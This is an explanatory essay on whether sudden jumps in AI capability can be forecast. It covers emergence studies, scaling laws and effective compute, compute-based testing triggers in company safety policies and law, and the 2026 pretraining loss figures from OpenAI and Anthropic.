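Snell and colleagues took on the hardest version of the forecasting problem, in which every available model performs at chance. They fine-tuned existing models, which means training them a little further on examples of one task. Performance stays flat and then rises as models get stronger, both for fine-tuned models and for models that only see a few examples in their prompt, but the rise begins in weaker models with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on more examples makes it begin in weaker models still. Researchers can therefore measure how the starting point shifts as the number of examples shrinks, and extrapolate to the case with almost none.

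They worked with OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took saved copies of the smallest model from different points in its training, called checkpoints, and fine-tuned each on varying amounts of data. They described performance with a hinge:

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B.

B is the floor, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the pretraining loss at which the rise begins. They then let E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

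E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The constants k, α and C come from fitting both equations to the data jointly. The forecast is the value of E when D is set to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The held-out 7- and 13-billion-parameter models showed where the rise actually began.

The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). On all four, the forecast was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true starting point. To find out how early they could have made the forecast, Snell and colleagues removed the best of the small checkpoints and tried again. The forecast still worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. Before GPT-4, OpenAI had made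 forecasts with a thousand times less compute, but for abilities that its smaller models already showed.

A factor of four is about the interval at which some developers' safety policies have called for new tests, so at best the method gives warning roughly one round of tests ahead. It indicates where a rise will begin but not how steep it will be. Snell and colleagues also compared alternative formulas on the same four tasks, so the best one may look more accurate than it is. They then tried a harder task, a set of programming problems called APPS, of which no LLaMA 2 model solved more than 0.16%. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion, so nobody has been able to check the forecast. Applying the method to a dangerous ability would require collecting examples of it and training models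 on them.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the scores of 77 public models on ordinary benchmarks instead of training new models. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a sort of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these three numbers, but the numbers still predict a model's score on harder tasks. Using chatbots weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on two collections of tasks. Both forecasts depended heavily on programming skill.

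Ruan and colleagues also revisited four of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. With dozens of models instead of a handful, the jumps became smooth S-curves, and the results of weaker models could be used to predict where the rise would come. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate. Because such predictions are easier to make once the results are known, they published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them on newer models four months later. The forecasts held up for the 20 models tested, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

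There are three reasons for caution. The method requires some of the weaker models to score at least slightly above chance, so it does not solve the problem that Snell and colleagues set themselves. The check also closed on 1 September 2024, the month in which OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It shows that the relationship held for larger models of a familiar kind, but not whether it would have held through the change in training methods that brought about the acceleration of 2024. Finally, the agent tasks were short by the standard of today's time horizons.

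### Identical training runs that end differently

Most of these charts have one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that generalised well and one that failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped abruptly from failure to success, as in the charts of 2022, but the share of successful runs rose gradually over the same range. Depending on the seed, performance across sizes could show a sudden jump or a nearly straight line.

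This is awkward for both sides of the earlier dispute. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss, so harsh scoring had not created them. But the size at which most runs succeeded was not the minimum size for the ability either. Some runs already succeeded in models with only two attention heads per layer or three layers, well below the apparent threshold. (An attention head is a component that decides which earlier words the model consults.)

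Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they approximated it. They took two Qwen2.5 models, scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer in 80 different ways, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group scoring near 0%, which never learned to answer in multiple-choice form, and a group scoring 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all learned to answer in that form. The ability that appeared at random was mostly answering in the right format, which is a simpler ability than one might infer from the MMLU charts. The evidence that luck plays this role in leading models is therefore indirect.

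Suppose 10% of training runs gain an ability at some model size, 30% at twice that size, 60% at four times and 90% at eight times. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 10% chance of first seeing the ability at the smallest size, 27% at twice that size, 38% at four times and 23% at eight times, with a 3% chance of never seeing it. Two developers using identical methods could therefore honestly report thresholds eight times apart. Any ratio read off a chart with one run per size is subject to the same chance variation.

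Because success depends partly on chance, training several small models can also give early warning. If the developer trained ten models at the smallest size instead of one, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded, and a success would show that the ability was within reach. Small runs are cheap, so this may be a better use of money than adding one more point to a scaling chart. It would not help below the minimum size at which any run can succeed.

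Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined training runs of Pythia, a set of open models with saved checkpoints and ten seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all the models at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. By the time of the jump, several attention heads had begun to focus on the words that mattered for the task. Copying those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump gave it most of the ability.

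If an ability depends on a particular internal part of a model, the formation of that part might be an early warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The ability was induction, which means noticing that one word followed another earlier in the text and predicting that it will do so again. Induction depends on an attention head that attends to the previous word. The timing of this head's formation almost perfectly predicted the timing of induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the median lead time was about 15% of the training run.

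Howe then tested the method for false alarms, which is rare in this literature. In an artificial language where looking at the previous word was useful for its own sake, the head formed in ten runs where induction could not develop. The simple sign gave a false alarm in all ten, while a stricter sign that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. A warning sign should have this kind of record, but this one covers a single well-understood ability in small models. Nobody has a comparable description of the parts behind skilled hacking or research judgement.

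### Forecasts across a thousandfold gap

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the longest forecast so far for an ability that small models seem to lack. When small models score zero on a benchmark, the researchers give them help and then work out what the score would be without it. One method shows the model the first part of a correct solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences each word that the weaker one writes.

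Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that score close to zero on their own. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit one equation to all sizes and all levels of help at once:

accuracy = max(F, b + (A − b) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the level of help, and σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier. F is the floor, and b and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. Forecasting a large model's performance means entering its compute and setting H to zero. Because C and H are added inside the curve, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying training compute by a fixed factor. This holds within one model family and one benchmark, and only approximately, because the pattern fits some family-benchmark pairs better than others.

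Van Adrichem and colleagues ran their main test on Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Without help, these models scored near zero on GSM8K until 10²² FLOP. With half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The researchers then applied the teacher method to only the models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. The forecast from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and three benchmarks, help reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

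A thousandfold gap is far larger than the fourfold gap of 2024, though the two figures are not quite comparable, because one concerns an accuracy score and the other the point where a rise begins. The thousandfold result also comes from a single series of models on a single benchmark, with a teacher that was given the solution. The main comparison leaves out forecasts for every case in which no model in the family ever scored above zero. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, but the comparison therefore cannot show how often the method would predict an ability that then failed to appear, which matters as much for an early warning sign as the error in points.

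Short-range forecasting is more routine. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tracks indirect measures of ability through a single training run. In pretraining, it extrapolates them to about four times the compute, with small errors on all six benchmarks. In later stages of training, it extrapolates them a little less than twofold. This shorter range is a concern because recent gains have come increasingly from those stages.

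How predictably performance improves with scale depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a simple, predictable line. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in set-up could also change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose predictably with scale in one group's experiments but varied erratically in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same text.

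Some of this disorder may come from careless small experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but got an accurate one with 256. However, their law is for pretraining loss, and they warn that small errors compound when extrapolating it. To get from loss to abilities, they rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if the training data stay the same, but developers change their data with every generation.

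### Is there a fixed ratio?

The scales at which abilities appeared in the list Wei and colleagues published in 2022 are evidence against a predictable increase. Eight-digit addition with written working appeared at 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and success on the Word in Context benchmark at 2.5 × 10²⁴, about 28,000 times more. On one set of arithmetic problems, LaMDA needed five times as much compute as GPT-3. Some apparent ratios also depend on which models happened to exist. In GPT-3, three-digit addition appeared at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and four- and five-digit addition at 3.1 × 10²³, about 13 times more. That is the gap in compute between the two largest GPT-3 models. The longer sums could have become feasible anywhere in between, so one or two more digits may not require 13 times the compute.

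Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, and that better data could lower it. In one of their examples, training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of those trained with up to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and helped only at around 10²³. Soon afterwards, another group got the same behaviour from smaller models with a different architecture.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how much improvements in training change the scale needed for a given ability over time. Using thousands of open models, they estimated the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute, after all later training. They fitted this ceiling to models from one period and compared it with models from the next. The ceiling hardly moved on four of six benchmarks,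 which mainly covered knowledge and general reasoning. On hard mathematics problems it kept rising, so the best models in each period scored higher with the same pretraining compute. A ratio between compute and mathematical skill therefore goes out of date as training methods improve.

New abilities do not appear at a fixed increase in scale. But researchers can often find early signs of an ability in models that appear to lack it, provided they know which task to test and compare models from one family built to the same recipe. They do this by giving partial credit, fine-tuning the models, offering them help, or training the same small model many times. If ordinary test scores show no early signs before a jump, that is only weak evidence that there were none. Many jumps that looked unforeseeable in 2022 had early signs that the tests of the time could not detect, which makes the hidden thresholds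 that Yudkowsky and Soares fear somewhat less mysterious.

The prediction methods covered here don't address the worry about abilities nobody has thought of, because each one begins with a person choosing a task and writing questions. Several also require worked solutions or training examples. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a model accepts any input on any subject, so whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask about them.

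## What a tenfold increase in compute foretells

New abilities do not appear at a fixed increase in scale, yet the first official warning signs for AI were increases in scale. One reason is that a developer can work out the training compute of a model before training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

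where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 300 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer knows this when reserving the chips. A benchmark score exists only once there is a model to test. The other reason was that Kaplan and colleagues had found a regular relationship between compute and pretraining loss, which suggested that the count said something about the finished model.

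### What the scaling law promises

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute C, the loss followed

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a fitted constant. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Dividing the loss after a tenfold increase by the loss before it gives

L(10C) / L(C) = 10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89.

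Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. With Kaplan and colleagues' constants, a training run of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ends with a loss of 2.66, and a run ten times larger ends at 2.37. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 7.0% to 9.4%. The larger model predicts text better, but nobody can tell from these figures whether it can add three-digit numbers.

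Average loss can hide large changes in performance on a particular task. Suppose a task takes 50 independent steps and the model's loss on each step is 0.05, so it completes the task 8% of the time. If the loss on all text falls by 11%, success rises only to 11%. If the loss on these steps falls by 90% while the loss on other text falls by 11%, success rises to 78%. When such steps make up a thousandth of the training text, the average loss would be almost the same in both cases. Models with equal loss can also differ in skill.

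The 11% figure also cannot hold indefinitely, because some of what people write is unpredictable, which keeps loss above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes this floor in the law and treats the exponent as a local fit that can change from one range of scales to another. If a model's loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, a fall to 1.91 is less than 5% of the total loss but 30% of the remaining possible improvement. A small percentage fall can therefore be a substantial improvement, though nobody knows exactly where the floor is.

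### Effective compute

Effective compute also counts gains in training efficiency, which recent estimates put slightly ahead of the growth in operations. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chan and colleagues use an estimate, from Ho and colleagues' work on benchmarks, that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Over a year that is a factor of 2^(12/4.5), or about 6.3. Multiplying the two gives

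5 × 6.3 ≈ 32,

so effective compute grows about 32-fold a year and tenfold in about eight months. The table compares the two rates. The second column gives the fall in loss from Kaplan and colleagues' law.

| Increase | Fall in loss | Time at 5× a year (training compute) | Time at 32× a year (effective compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3% | 5 months | 2.4 months |
| 4× | 7% | 10 months | 5 months |
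| 10× | 11% | 17 months | 8 months |
| 100× | 21% | 34 months | 16 months |

The time needed for a tenfold increase in effective compute depends more on the efficiency estimate than on the uncertainty about hardware. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute, fourfold to sixfold a year, moves that time only between 7.6 and 8.5 months. If efficiency took nine months to double, the increase would take 11 months.

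Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful. Chan and colleagues point out that some improvements yield substantial gains only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. Because hardware and software improved together, an estimate of software progress may include gains that depended on more hardware. If compute stopped growing, efficiency might therefore grow more slowly than 6.3-fold a year.

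Effective compute is also harder to know in advance, which is the advantage that made compute attractive as a warning sign. A developer can count operations before a run, but can measure efficiency only by training models and comparing the results. Some of the warning time has therefore passed by the time anyone knows that a run was a tenfold increase in effective compute.

### The triggers in company policies and law

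In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments on catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). In a statement for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain, Anthropic described testing for dangerous abilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". The interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would still be well short of the dangerous ability at the next round of tests.

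The buffer required Anthropic to predict abilities from compute. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques could not do this with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. That is reasonable as long as improvement stays smooth, but a buffer is most useful when abilities jump suddenly.

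Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and now also required it after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results out of a model had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no better way to estimate their effect. Effective compute is currently estimated to grow fourfold in about five months, so the two triggers would nearly coincide.

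OpenAI set a tighter trigger in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), promising tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". If effective compute grew 32-fold a year, the first condition alone would require new tests about every ten weeks. The second sensibly allowed for capability rising without more compute, though OpenAI would decide what counted as a breakthrough.

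Both companies have since moved away from these triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead covers every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. It did not include dropping the twofold trigger in its list of twelve key changes from the earlier version.

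Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy now uses effective compute mainly to explain what doubling the pace of progress means. In its example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), as much as in two normal years. At the 32-fold annual rate estimated above, doubling the pace would mean about a thousandfold increase in a year.

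Laws still use compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, though its developer can rebut the presumption. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet these two laws, that its legal obligations depend on compute thresholds but its own Preparedness Framework does not.

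These thresholds determine which developers have duties, and they are fairly easy to apply for that purpose. They are poor signs of a jump because the capability that a given amount of compute buys changes over time. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today could be matched with 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 months, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. The largest training runs, meanwhile, already far exceed the European threshold. Epoch AI puts the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times that threshold. Knowing that such a model crossed it adds almost nothing to what the developer's previous model already showed.

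### Capability without a matching rise in compute

The 2024 acceleration in AI capability is the clearest example of a jump that could not have been predicted from training compute alone. The annual gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 6 points to 14, but Epoch AI still fits a single growth rate to training compute since 2020. At that rate, compute grows tenfold every 17 months, so a tenfold increase came with about 9 index points before the acceleration and about 20 after it.

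METR's time horizons show the same pattern. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, notes that compute and time horizons had both historically grown three- or fourfold a year. Growth in time horizons then sped up to about tenfold a year, although spending on compute did not accelerate. After two years at the faster pace, time horizons were about ten times longer than they would have been on the old trend. The essay attributes this to developers finding a way to use reinforcement learning that raised capability with a small fraction of total training compute.

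An invented run shows why the total misses this. Suppose pretraining takes 99 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 109 | 9% |
| 100 | 199 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 452% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute barely changes total compute, but the third makes up most of it. A forecast based on total compute can therefore miss the gains from a new training method while that method uses little compute. Total compute becomes informative again once the method takes up much of the budget.

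On this reasoning, the essay predicted that progress would return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027, when developers could no longer multiply reinforcement learning so cheaply. The ECI showed no such slowdown by early November 2026, when Epoch AI still estimated growth at 14 points a year. A slowdown could still come later, and other sources of progress may have replaced the growth in reinforcement learning. Compute figures for each training stage would help settle the question, but developers rarely publish them. Even the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports may not disclose a model's cost or size.

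### Larger runs with no jump

Using a tenfold increase in compute as a warning sign risks false alarms because such increases happen at regular intervals. According to Epoch AI, the trend in training compute has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, which makes four tenfold increases. A warning at each one would have come about every 17 months, whether or not capability then jumped. By Bayes' rule, a sign that is equally common with and without a jump does not change the probability of a jump.

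A training run far above the trend would be more informative because it would be rare, but its results could still disappoint. The best-known possible example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far. It improved on GPT-4o, its non-reasoning predecessor, so the extra scale had some benefit. But OpenAI's smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming, and some observers concluded that scaling had stopped working. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot compare the gain with what a scaling law would have predicted. The case shows that a bigger run need not produce the best model, but it is weak evidence that the relationship between compute and loss no longer held.

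The scaling law holds when model size and data grow together, so a larger run can improve capability less than expected if data falls short. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when either stayed fixed, and estimated that a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Unless synthetic data or practice with checkable tasks fills the gap, false alarms from very large pretraining runs could become more common.

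### What compute can still show

Compute still helps predict what a developer will be able to attempt. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest one it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Outsiders can see such a site long before anyone trains a model there. This gives far more warning than a benchmark does, but only of added capacity, which a company may use to serve customers or run many small experiments without any jump in capability.

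The same evidence can also help predict a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and may reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17. Epoch AI also observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, which cannot continue once they hold a large share of that total. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew only that fast, a tenfold increase would take two and a half years.

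People who extrapolate smooth trends can use these figures to estimate when the next large models will arrive, provided they refit the relationship between compute and capability whenever training methods change. Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be hidden thresholds, so for them each increase is another chance to cross one, and nobody can tell from the amount of compute which increase will do it. That amount can at most be used to schedule tests, as it was in the policies of 2023. People who expect bottlenecks would see chips as one constraint among several, so more chips would speed up progress only if data, experiments and research judgement kept up.

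Raw compute is least useful as a warning sign under the feedback-loop view, because a software-driven explosion would happen on a roughly constant stock of chips. Compute would be a somewhat better sign if useful experiments turned out to need ever more chips.

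## What breaks in loss and benchmark trends show

Unlike training compute, which measures what a developer puts into a model, pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage of training. Because it is available before the model is refined with reinforcement learning or tested on a benchmark, it might give an earlier warning than test scores. Leading companies mostly kept their recent loss figures secret until November 2026, when OpenAI published its own, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. The figures do not match the benchmark trends. In 2024 the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster while OpenAI's loss barely changed, and in 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster while the index kept rising at the same rate.

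### What loss measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text of T tokens is

loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

where p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for loss. If a model gives probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10% to three successive tokens, its loss is 1.07 and its perplexity is 2.9. It was about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely tokens.

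With base-2 logarithms, the same formula gives an answer in bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that this is the average number of bits per token a compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his case for loss on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks most techniques for building specific abilities only harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. The idea is plausible for difficult text, because following a proof helps predict its next line.

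### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Pachocki gave loss figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732 by November 2026.

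METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

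The effect of these slopes on a single prediction depends on the base of the logarithm. Training software normally uses natural logarithms. If these figures do too, a fall in loss of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by 2.2% (a factor of e^0.022), and a fall of 0.156 raises it by 17%. A model that typically gave the correct token a probability of 40.5% would give it 41.4% after a year at the old pace and 47.3% after a year at the new one. If the figures were in bits, the yearly rises would be 1.5% and 11%. In either unit, the new slope is 7.1 times the old one.

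The bend depends more on which models one compares. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the data, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, from February 2025, which had a loss of 0.876. If one tracks only the lowest loss so far, the record fell by about 0.017 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and by about 0.067 a year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is still a large break, though the rate rose slightly less than fourfold.

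A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also have distorted the measurements. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is unsure whether the published figures correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that makes fewer, longer tokens raises it even if the model compresses the file equally well. If the new tokenizer cut the sample into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's uncorrected loss would be about 0.045 too high, enough to hide two years of progress at the old pace. The early line would then look flatter, and the bend sharper, than they really were. This could not explain the fall after February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

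The sample is another concern. OpenAI admits that it is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of 19 openly available models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and found that the three measures correlated strongly. This offers some reassurance, but the models were not OpenAI's. If OpenAI's coding agents wrote part of the sample, its newer models might also predict that code well for a reason that has little to do with general ability.

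### A backlog of research, or faster research?

One explanation for the bend is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up, as the feedback-loop view predicts. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, was conceivable as soon as 2027, which suggests that he expects most of the effect to come later. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

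The other explanation does not require AI to have helped with the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend. Once pretraining worked again, OpenAI could apply the accumulated human research and use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the training behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Since the largest runs take three or four months, that leaves time for one or more scale-ups. gw calls this the null hypothesis that any claim about acceleration has to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

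Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) support the catch-up explanation. Anthropic measures loss on different text and in different units, so the heights of the two curves can't be compared. Percentage changes are a little more comparable because a fixed difference in token length cancels out, but the difference in text remains.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
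|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to early 2025 | 0.313 to 0.279 (−11%) | 0.91 to 0.902 (−1%) |
| Early 2025 to autumn 2026 | 0.279 to 0.237 (−15%) | 0.902 to 0.761 (−16%) |

The first row runs from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from GPT-4 to o3, and the second continues to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two companies improved by similar percentages in the second period, but OpenAI had hardly improved in the first. This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic started from a weaker model and had more easy gains available, and leaving out GPT-4.5 makes OpenAI's progress look flatter. Techkoll reports that METR also thinks OpenAI's flat stretch partly explains the contrast between the two curves.

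Anthropic's loss may also have started to fall faster. It fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, to reach 0.225 with an unreleased model from November. That comparison uses released models at the start and an internal one at the end, which shortens the last interval by however long Anthropic would wait before a release. For the same reason, METR was right to leave the equivalent OpenAI model out of its fit.

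The scaling law from the previous section also supports the view that the 2026 fall in loss was a catch-up. Under that law, cutting loss from 0.902 to 0.761 takes about 30 times the effective compute, roughly a year's growth at the current estimated rate. By this estimate the fall is unremarkable, but the years without progress need explaining. The estimate is rough because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to much smaller models and ordinary text.

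Data from the next year or so should help distinguish the explanations. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.041 a year on average. If the company was working through a backlog, its pace should drop back towards that figure once the backlog is gone. If AI is speeding up the research, the pace should stay near 0.156 a year or increase. Both explanations could be partly true, and OpenAI might slow down after clearing the backlog but keep some of its speed because of AI.

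The difference in pace affects when OpenAI would reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities." Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, that would take two and a half to four months at the new pace, or nine to fifteen months if loss fell by 0.041 a year. Pachocki says he does not know what the capabilities will be. He reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, but nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

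### Why the benchmark index kept its pace

METR finds no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index to match the sevenfold change in the slope of loss. If that change means that AI is improving seven times faster, benchmarks should reflect it.

The way Epoch AI builds the ECI helps explain how this can happen. Epoch fits the S-shaped equation given at the start to all the available scores at once, which yields a capability for each model and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark. Not every model has to take every test, because if models A and B share one test, and B and C share another, the fit can place A and C on the same scale. Todd says the index includes 37 benchmarks. The equation depends only on α(C − D), so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling both and halving α. Epoch therefore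 has to choose the zero and the unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A year's progress of 14 points is 70% of the distance between those two models.

The index thus measures finished models, which can write long chains of reasoning before they answer, while loss measures how well a base model predicts one token at a time. On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed that this difference explains the discrepancy. As Techkoll describes their hypothesis, models differ both in how well they predict and in how effectively they use many output tokens, and both affect scores on benchmarks that don't limit output length. OpenAI's models have sometimes improved more in prediction and sometimes more in their use of output tokens.

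Suppose pretraining contributes 2 index points a year and better use of output tokens contributes 12. If the contributions then change to 9 and 5, loss falls several times faster, but the index still rises by 14 points a year. The break in the loss trend would be a weak sign of a jump by itself, but a strong one if the use of output tokens also started improving quickly again. The index trend would not change until both were improving quickly at the same time.

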